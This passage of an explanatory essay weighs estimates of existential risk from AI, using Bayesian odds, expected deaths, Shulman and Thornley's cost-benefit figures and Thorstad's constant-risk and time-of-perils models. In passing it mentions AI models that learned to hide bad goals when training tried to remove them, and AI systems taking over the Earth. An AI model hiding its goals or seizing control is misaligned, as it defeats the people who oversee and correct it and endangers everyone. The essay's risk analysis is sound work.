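The first claim sounds strange, because one figure is ten times the other. It makes more sense in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. Evidence multiplies odds, so an observation that is five times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false makes the odds five times higher, whatever they were before.

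One in ten is odds of 1 to 9, and one in a hundred is odds of 1 to 99:

(1/9) ÷ (1/99) = 11

The sceptic would therefore need evidence that is 11 times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't. That is about 3.5 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds.

It doesn't take much evidence to move from the sceptic's one in a hundred to Ord's one in ten. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides. Each time it lands heads, the odds that it is the trick coin double, so the evidence needed is equivalent to between three and four heads in a row. A positive result from a medical test that detects 88 percent of cases and gives a false alarm for 8 percent of healthy people is equally strong evidence. It would raise a patient's chance of having the disease from 1 percent to 10 percent.

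Evidence about AI is less direct, because people can learn about the conditions for a catastrophe but not whether one is coming. Suppose the sceptic puts the risk at 18 percent if alignment is hard and 0.1 percent if it is easy, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is hard. Her overall estimate is then about 1 percent. To reach 10 percent, she would have to raise the chance that alignment is hard to about 55 percent. That would take evidence that is more than twenty times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy.

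Someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred might move towards Ord's one in ten if several companies tried quite different ways of removing bad goals from their models and each one only taught the models to hide those goals better. One such failure, like the experiment with o3, should move her much less. Several failures of the same method would add little to the first, since whatever made it fail once would probably make it fail again. Ord could likewise move towards her estimate if a method kept working as systems became far more capable.

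Even a small amount of evidence can be hard to find. The AI specialists and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament started closer together in odds than Ord and his sceptic, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Ord's reasoning also works in the other direction. Evidence 11 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't would raise his estimate from 10 percent to 55 percent. In these terms, he is as close to someone who thinks catastrophe slightly more likely than not as he is to the sceptic.

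### Expected deaths

Ord's second claim, that the risk is a priority at either figure, rests partly on the number of people alive. In 2026 he mentioned 80 million expected deaths to 80,000 Hours, using the sceptic's figure of 1 percent and a population of eight billion. His own figure of 10 percent gives 800 million.

The 80 million expected deaths at 1 percent is an average over all the possibilities, not a prediction. By far the most likely outcome at that risk is that AI kills nobody in this way. The figure also assumes that the catastrophe is extinction, while Ord's one in ten includes futures in which people survive without control. If only a quarter of AI takeovers led to extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, and the rest killed nobody, the expected deaths would be 200 million at Ord's figure and 20 million at the sceptic's. Twenty million is well below the death toll of the Second World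 War, but still enormous compared with most of the dangers that governments spend money on.

### What would a government pay?

A large expected loss doesn't show that a particular measure is worth its cost. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad), Shulman and Thornley tried to work out which measures are worth funding. They used cost-benefit analysis, as American agencies already do for road safety and pollution. Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, but Shulman and Thornley left future generations out because they wanted an argument that a democratic government could act on even if most voters cared only about people alive today.

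American agencies estimate what people will pay to lower their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per death prevented, and its lowest was about $7 million.

Shulman and Thornley used Ord's estimates of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics, and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, they combine to about 17 percent over a century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. They assumed that any of these disasters would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people. An average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is then about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

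They then priced a package of measures, which includes vaccines, protective equipment, a network that looks for new pathogens in waste water, arms control and AI safety research. They put its cost at under $400 billion over a decade and assumed that it would lower the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At the lowest value for a life, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit comes later than the cost, they reduced it by 7 percent a year for ten years:

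$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The package passes even on these cautious assumptions. With a 0.5-point reduction, which they consider more realistic, it is worth over 20 times what it costs, using the main value for a life and a 3 percent discount rate.

Ord's one in ten doesn't appear in that last calculation. It only helps to make the reduction of 0.1 points believable, and Shulman and Thornley say that it often suffices for the risks to "exceed some low value". They don't work out that value for AI alone, but their numbers make it possible. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and at $646 billion for each 0.1 points, this spending pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0015 points. The table shows what share of the danger from AI that would be:

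| Risk from AI over a century | Risk over a decade | Share that $10 billion must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (Ord) | 1.05% | 0.15% |
| 1 in 100 (the sceptic) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 2,000 (Fodor) | 0.005% | 31% |

Someone who thinks that $10 billion of research could remove 2 percent of the risk should support it at either of the first two figures. At Fodor's figure, the research would have to remove almost a third of the risk to be worth the money. These shares assume, as Shulman and Thornley do, that every AI catastrophe in Ord's estimate would kill billions. If only a quarter of them did, each share would be four times as high. Ord and the sceptic could still easily support the spending, but at Fodor's figure even removing the whole risk wouldn't justify it.

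The difference matters for expensive measures. On the same cautious assumptions, removing all of the decade's risk from AI would be worth about $6.8 trillion to Americans if the risk is one in ten, and about $650 billion if it is one in a hundred. If a ten-year ban on the most powerful systems removed the whole risk but cost Americans $2 trillion in lost products and medicines, Ord should support it and the sceptic should oppose it. They could both call AI a key global priority and still disagree about the moratorium that Ord now wants, unless his other arguments for it persuaded her.

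### If the risk is the same in every century

Ord also counts the people who might live later, which seems to make the exact figure even less important. If the future could last millions of years, almost any chance of losing it looks worth preventing. David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that this is a mistake. Using Ord's own model, he argues that a high estimate of the risk usually weakens the case for reducing it.

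Years before the book, Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, found that on a simple and natural model the value of reducing the risk is "large, but not overwhelming". Adamczewski (2017), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, developed the model further. It assumes that every century humanity lives through has the same value, *v*, that the risk in every century is the same, *r*, and that a catastrophe means extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

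v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If humanity gets through this century, it gains one century and then has the same future ahead of it again. Surviving this century is therefore worth:

v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and has no effect on later centuries. It raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so it is worth:

f × r × v/r = f × v

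The risk has cancelled out. Halving it is worth half a century of human life, whatever it was to begin with:

| Risk in every century | Value of surviving this century | Extra chance of survival if people halve this century's risk | Value of halving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 6*v* | 1 in 12 | 0.5*v* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000*v* | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5*v* |

In the New York Review of Books example, halving the risk for only one century gains half a century of civilisation whether the risk is high or low. There is less to save when the risk is high, because humanity probably won't last long anyway, and less danger to remove when it is low, though there is more to save. A manuscript of Adamczewski's paper, under the name Sittler, quotes Ord as saying there is "no sweet spot between these extremes". Ord thought half a century was a reasonable gain for the effort, since halving the risk might mean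 giving up new technologies or living under much stronger surveillance.

The cancellation applies to the total risk, but Ord and his sceptic disagree only about the part from AI. Ord's estimates for the other dangers add up to about 9 percent, so a sceptic who accepts them but gives AI 1 percent has a total of about one in ten. Suppose a programme halves the risk from AI alone. For Ord, this removes 5 percentage points of risk and surviving the century is worth 6*v*, so the programme is worth about 0.3*v*. For the sceptic, it removes half a point and surviving is worth 10*v*, so the programme is worth about 0.05*v*. The size of the risk from AI therefore still matters on the constant-risk model, but it changes the programme's value by a factor of six rather than ten.

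Thorstad tried making the model more favourable to Ord. If successive centuries are worth *v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on, and the risk per century is *r*, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*/*r*. The reduction is then worth more than if every century had the same value, but it is worth less the higher the risk is. In a short version for an Oxford ethics blog, Thorstad writes that in this case somebody who thinks the risk is 100 times greater than he does should be 100 times less enthusiastic about reducing it. Lasting reductions are also worth less than one might expect. If every century has the same value and the risk is 20 percent per century, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century for ever would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

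Ord had already accepted part of this. *Existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his claim that the work is worthwhile whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is low, the future being protected is more valuable, and if it is high, people have probably neglected it, so extra effort achieves more.

### Will the risk fall?

Ord can avoid Thorstad's conclusion if the danger is temporary, which is how he describes the Precipice. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Sagan's. He shows that it could make reducing the risk enormously valuable, provided the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. The table in the journal version, *High risk, low reward*, gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk is 20 percent per century until the danger passes:

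| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to devote a lot to surviving, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have left.

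Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. The largest countries already contain more than a twentieth of the world's people, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk as those countries have now. Thorstad doesn't think that is nearly enough. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but he thinks an AI system that had taken over the Earth could probably deal with "a few stubborn Martian colonists".

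Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and their lives become more worth protecting, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while the dangers that worry Ord most come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a technique for pushing an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, and Ord says they don't.

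Some critics think Thorstad's position depends on more confidence than anyone can have. One reply in the discussion of *the discount rate is not zero* is that the position requires near-certainty that humanity never reaches a safe and stable state. A commenter on *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* calculated that under a permanent risk of one in 10,000 a year, civilisation would have about a 10^−43 chance of lasting another million years. Assuming such a risk therefore amounts to assuming that long-lived civilisations are impossible. In an argument on Thorstad's side, Sittler notes that if reaching the end of technological progress required 500 inventions, each with its own 1 percent chance of destroying humanity, the chance of getting there would be under 1 percent.

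In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that matters most here, that AI could itself end the dangerous period, for instance if a single authority used it to manage every other risk. He considered the question too complicated for the paper. A simpler reason to expect the risk from AI to fall is that humans will stop being the most capable beings on Earth only once. But that wouldn't be enough for Ord's argument. If the risk from AI disappeared after this century and his other dangers stayed at 9 percent, surviving the century would be worth only about 11*v*. To reach the one in 1,000 in Thorstad's table, the other risks, mostly from engineered pandemics and from dangers nobody has thought of, would have to fall about ninetyfold.

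Nobody knows whether they will, but a person can give it a probability. Suppose Ord and his sceptic both think there is a 10 percent chance that the total risk drops to one in 1,000 after this century, and a 90 percent chance that it never falls. If it drops, surviving this century is worth 1,000*v*, and halving the risk from AI is worth 50*v* to Ord and 5*v* to the sceptic. If it doesn't, the values are the 0.3*v* and 0.05*v* from before:

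Ord: (0.1 × 50) + (0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 5.3

Sceptic: (0.1 × 5) + (0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.5

Ord should value halving the risk at about five centuries of human life, and the sceptic at about half a century. These values again differ by nearly the same factor of ten as their risk estimates. Even the smaller value would justify a very large effort, and nearly all of that value comes from the 10 percent chance that the danger passes.
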